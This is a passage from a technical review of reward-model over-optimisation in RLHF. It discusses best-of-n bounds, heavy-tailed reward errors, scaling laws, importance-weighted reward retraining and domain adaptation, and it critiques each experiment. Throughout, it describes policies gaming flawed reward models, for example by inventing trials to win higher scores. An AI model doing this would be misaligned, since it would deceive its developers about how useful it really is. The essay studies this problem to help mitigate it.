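The first term shrinks as n grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good response. The second term grows, because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. Huang and colleagues constructed cases where the regret grows like ε√n, so a better proof could not remove that term. Even with the ideal n, the guarantee is of the order of (Cε²)^(1/3), compared with (Cε²)^(1/2) for the best possible method. If Cε² is 0.001, these expressions are about 0.10 and 0.03.

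They also describe a method that reaches the better rate. It penalizes the policy for raising its coverage coefficient, with strength β. The resulting policy raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. In the example with the invented trials, β = 0.05 would limit the invented trials to 10% of answers however many candidates the policy wrote, and the average true reward would be 0.77, higher than best-of-n achieves at any n. With β close to 0, though, the invented trials would dominate again. The right β depends on the reward model's error and on the coverage, which the developer may not know.

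Another condition concerns how extreme the reward model's errors are. Developers commonly penalise a policy for its KL divergence from the original policy, which is the average of ln w over the new policy's responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning huge errors are extremely rare, loosening this penalty leads to arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the original. In the paper's measurements, existing reward models appeared light-tailed. That is reassuring, but the light-tailed result requires utility to have no upper limit. In the invented trials, an error of just 1 point does the damage because good answers can't score above 0.9.

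Coverage can also deteriorate when the reward is correct. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case where the original policy gives the second-best response twice the probability of the best one. As training moves probability away from worthless responses, the average reward rises steadily, but the second-best response gains so much probability that the best one becomes exponentially rare by comparison. A developer who measured coverage only at the start would miss this decline.

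In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the most accurate reward model did not always produce the best policy, even when accuracy was measured on the policy's own responses. A reward model that gives all of a policy's responses nearly the same score gives the policy little to learn from, even if it ranks them correctly. But the reward model whose scores varied most was inaccurate, and training against it raised its scores more than the true reward.

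### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured over-optimisation systematically in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose roughly like the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. They also varied the number of comparisons but found no simple formula for its effect.

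Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a law. If K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons, the possible gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among responses and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of a large number N of random draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 ln N) above average.

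In the experiment, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Aouad and colleagues then selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the data are hardly enough to distinguish it from the proposed law. Returns diminished steeply as comparisons were added. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

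The law suggests letting K grow like ln(pM), so doubling the comparisons would justify about 0.7 more nats (natural-logarithm units) of KL divergence. A developer can't use it to choose an initial K, because nobody knows p. The theory also assumes that every response has an independent reward, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the growth may partly come from a wider range of prompts. A company that collected more comparisons on the same few prompts might gain less.

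### Reweighting the old comparisons

The direct remedy for a moving target is to keep collecting labels on the policy's latest responses, which is expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those the current policy would be likely to generate. For a comparison between responses a and b, the importance weight is

w = [π_new(a) × π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)],

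and the new reward model minimises the average of w times the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The developer can calculate w exactly, because both policies assign a probability to any text. A language model gives every text some probability, so the overlap that is missing between two languages exists here, at least formally.

The average is correct given unlimited data. With N comparisons, Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model's loss on the new policy's responses exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

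4W × (complexity of the model class) + W × L × √(2 ln(2/δ) / N),

where W is the largest possible weight and L the largest possible loss. They used 278,496 comparisons. At 95% confidence and with L = 1, the last term is 0.005 when W is 1, but 0.69 when W is 135. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, so by then the guarantee is worthless.

Weights much larger than 135 are easy to reach. Responses in the chatbot experiment had 106 tokens each. If the new policy makes every token in both responses 5% more likely, w is 1.05²¹², or about 31,000.

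Such uneven weights leave most of the data almost unused. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). If 10 of 1,000 comparisons have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of about 0.5, the effective sample size is 40, so the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average of 40 comparisons. An alternative formula in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), based on KL divergence, gives 199.

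*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains that the usual measure, effective sample size, is roughly N/C, where N is the number of samples and C is the coverage coefficient. Each comparison contains two responses, so C must be squared. In the example with invented trials, C is about 42 for the policy that picks the best of 100, so all 278,496 comparisons would give an effective sample size of about 160. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a more general rule, that accurate estimates need about e^KL samples. By that rule, the same dataset supports a policy only about 6 nats from the original, whereas Ackermann and colleagues plot training runs on a scale that extends to 80.

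They deal with this by raising each weight to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of 31,000 into 1.01, so the corrected loss is nearly the same as the ordinary one. The method still produced better policies. On summarisation, where another reward model was the judge, three rounds of training raised the win rate against reference summaries by 9 to 28 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the language model. In the chatbot experiment, the gains were about 3 points.

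The method also changes the KL penalty. After each round, it penalises distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. Ackermann and colleagues tested the parts separately on summarisation:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Resetting the optimiser and the value network | 60.0% |
| Moving the KL reference, same reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
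| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference alone provides about two-thirds of the largest gain. Each row is a single run, and the standard deviation between runs in the main experiment was 2 to 3 points, so the benefit of retraining is uncertain. Even if retraining does help, the weights may not be the reason. A freshly trained reward model probably has somewhat different errors, and a policy that has learned to exploit the old errors would lose that advantage. Retraining with all weights equal to 1 would test this, but the experiments don't include it. Less flattening, with powers from 0.001 to 0.03, didn't help, and gave win rates between 70% and 74% in no clear order.

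Importance weighting may well work when the policy has moved only slightly. Ackermann and colleagues used unflattened weights in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, and the corrected reward model brought the policy close to the optimum while ordinary training stagnated. For long texts, their results support moving the KL reference more strongly than they support the theory behind the weights.

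### A bound for the moving policy

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between what a developer measures at the end of training and what the policy really achieves. Both quantities are an average reward minus β times a KL penalty. The developer uses the reward model's scores, on m prompts with k responses each, and clips every log-probability ratio to between −τ and τ so that a few extreme values don't dominate. For a policy fixed in advance, the difference is at most the sum of three terms, with probability at least 1 − δ:

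| Source of error | Size | What a developer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ) × (√(ln(4/δ) / 2m) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2mk)) | Everything |
| Reward shift | ε√C | C only roughly; ε not from preference labels |
| Clipping | β × the average amount clipped off | An estimate from the policy's responses |

With 1,000 prompts, four responses each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.14 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Tang and colleagues also derive a rule for setting τ so that the fraction of responses clipped shrinks as the evaluation grows. In this case, that fraction would be about 14%.

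The reward-shift term is the one that matters for over-optimisation, and it can be accurate. For the invented trials at n = 100, ε is 0.1 and √C is 6.4, so the term is 0.64. The reward model actually overstates the average reward by 0.63. The two values are close because the policy has moved almost exactly to where the reward model's errors are. If the errors had been elsewhere, the term would still have been 0.64, which would have been far too pessimistic.

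The term also grows quickly as the policy moves away from the original. C is at least e^KL, so with ε = 0.1 the term reaches 1 by the time the policy is 4.6 nats away, at which point it rules nothing out.

The bound assumes that C is finite, but a change in the prompts can make it infinite even if the policy stays the same. This happens if the prompts in use include Kazakh ones and the labelled data contain none. C can also be finite but large. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. If 1% of the company's labelled prompts are expert questions but half of those in use are, the prompt factor is about 25. With the response factor of 42 for best-of-100, C could be over 1,000 and the reward-shift term over 3.

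A developer can estimate the response factor from the two policies' probabilities, although a sample may miss the rare responses with enormous weights that dominate it. The obstacle is that ε, the error against the true reward, typically can't be observed from preference labels, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Those labels don't fix the level of the scores for each prompt, so ε can be large even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

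### Re-adapting the reward model during training

Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, makes source and target embeddings alike without new labels or importance weights. They therefore tested it on a target domain that changed as the policy trained. After each of 20 passes of reinforcement learning, the policy wrote one response to every training prompt. DIAL then adapted the reward model, using the original comparisons as the source and those responses as the target.

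The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 227 prompts came from XSTest, a collection of questions that sound dangerous but may be harmless, such as how to kill a Python process. The true reward depended on whether the policy was right to comply or refuse, and a larger language model classified each response as compliance or refusal. In plots averaged over three runs, the policy trained with DIAL improved faster than one trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out evaluation data.

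With so few prompts, only a large difference would be convincing. An accuracy near 80% on 227 prompts has a standard error of 2.7 points, and three runs on the same prompts don't remove the uncertainty about how the policies would do on other prompts. Training also repeated the same questions 20 times, so the policy could have learned many of the answers individually. And complying or refusing is nearly a yes-or-no choice, which leaves less room for exploiting a reward model than a long answer full of citations does.

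DIAL's reward model received extra training on the original comparisons at every pass, which could have improved it without any adaptation. DIAL's learning rate also halved every five passes while the baseline's did not, though Wu and Choudhury report that the same schedule didn't help the baseline. A run with the extra training but no critic would show whether matching the embeddings mattered, as would the reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest responses.

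There is a theoretical reason to expect domain matching to cause problems later in training. Half of the responses in the original comparisons are the better ones, but a successful policy eventually writes mostly good responses. Matching the two sets would push some good responses towards the bad ones, as in Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for domains with different label frequencies. DIAL gives the matching a small weight, which may limit this effect. A longer run on a few thousand open-ended prompts, with people labelling a sample of responses after each pass, could show whether the adapted reward model stays accurate as the policy improves or starts to score its best responses too low.
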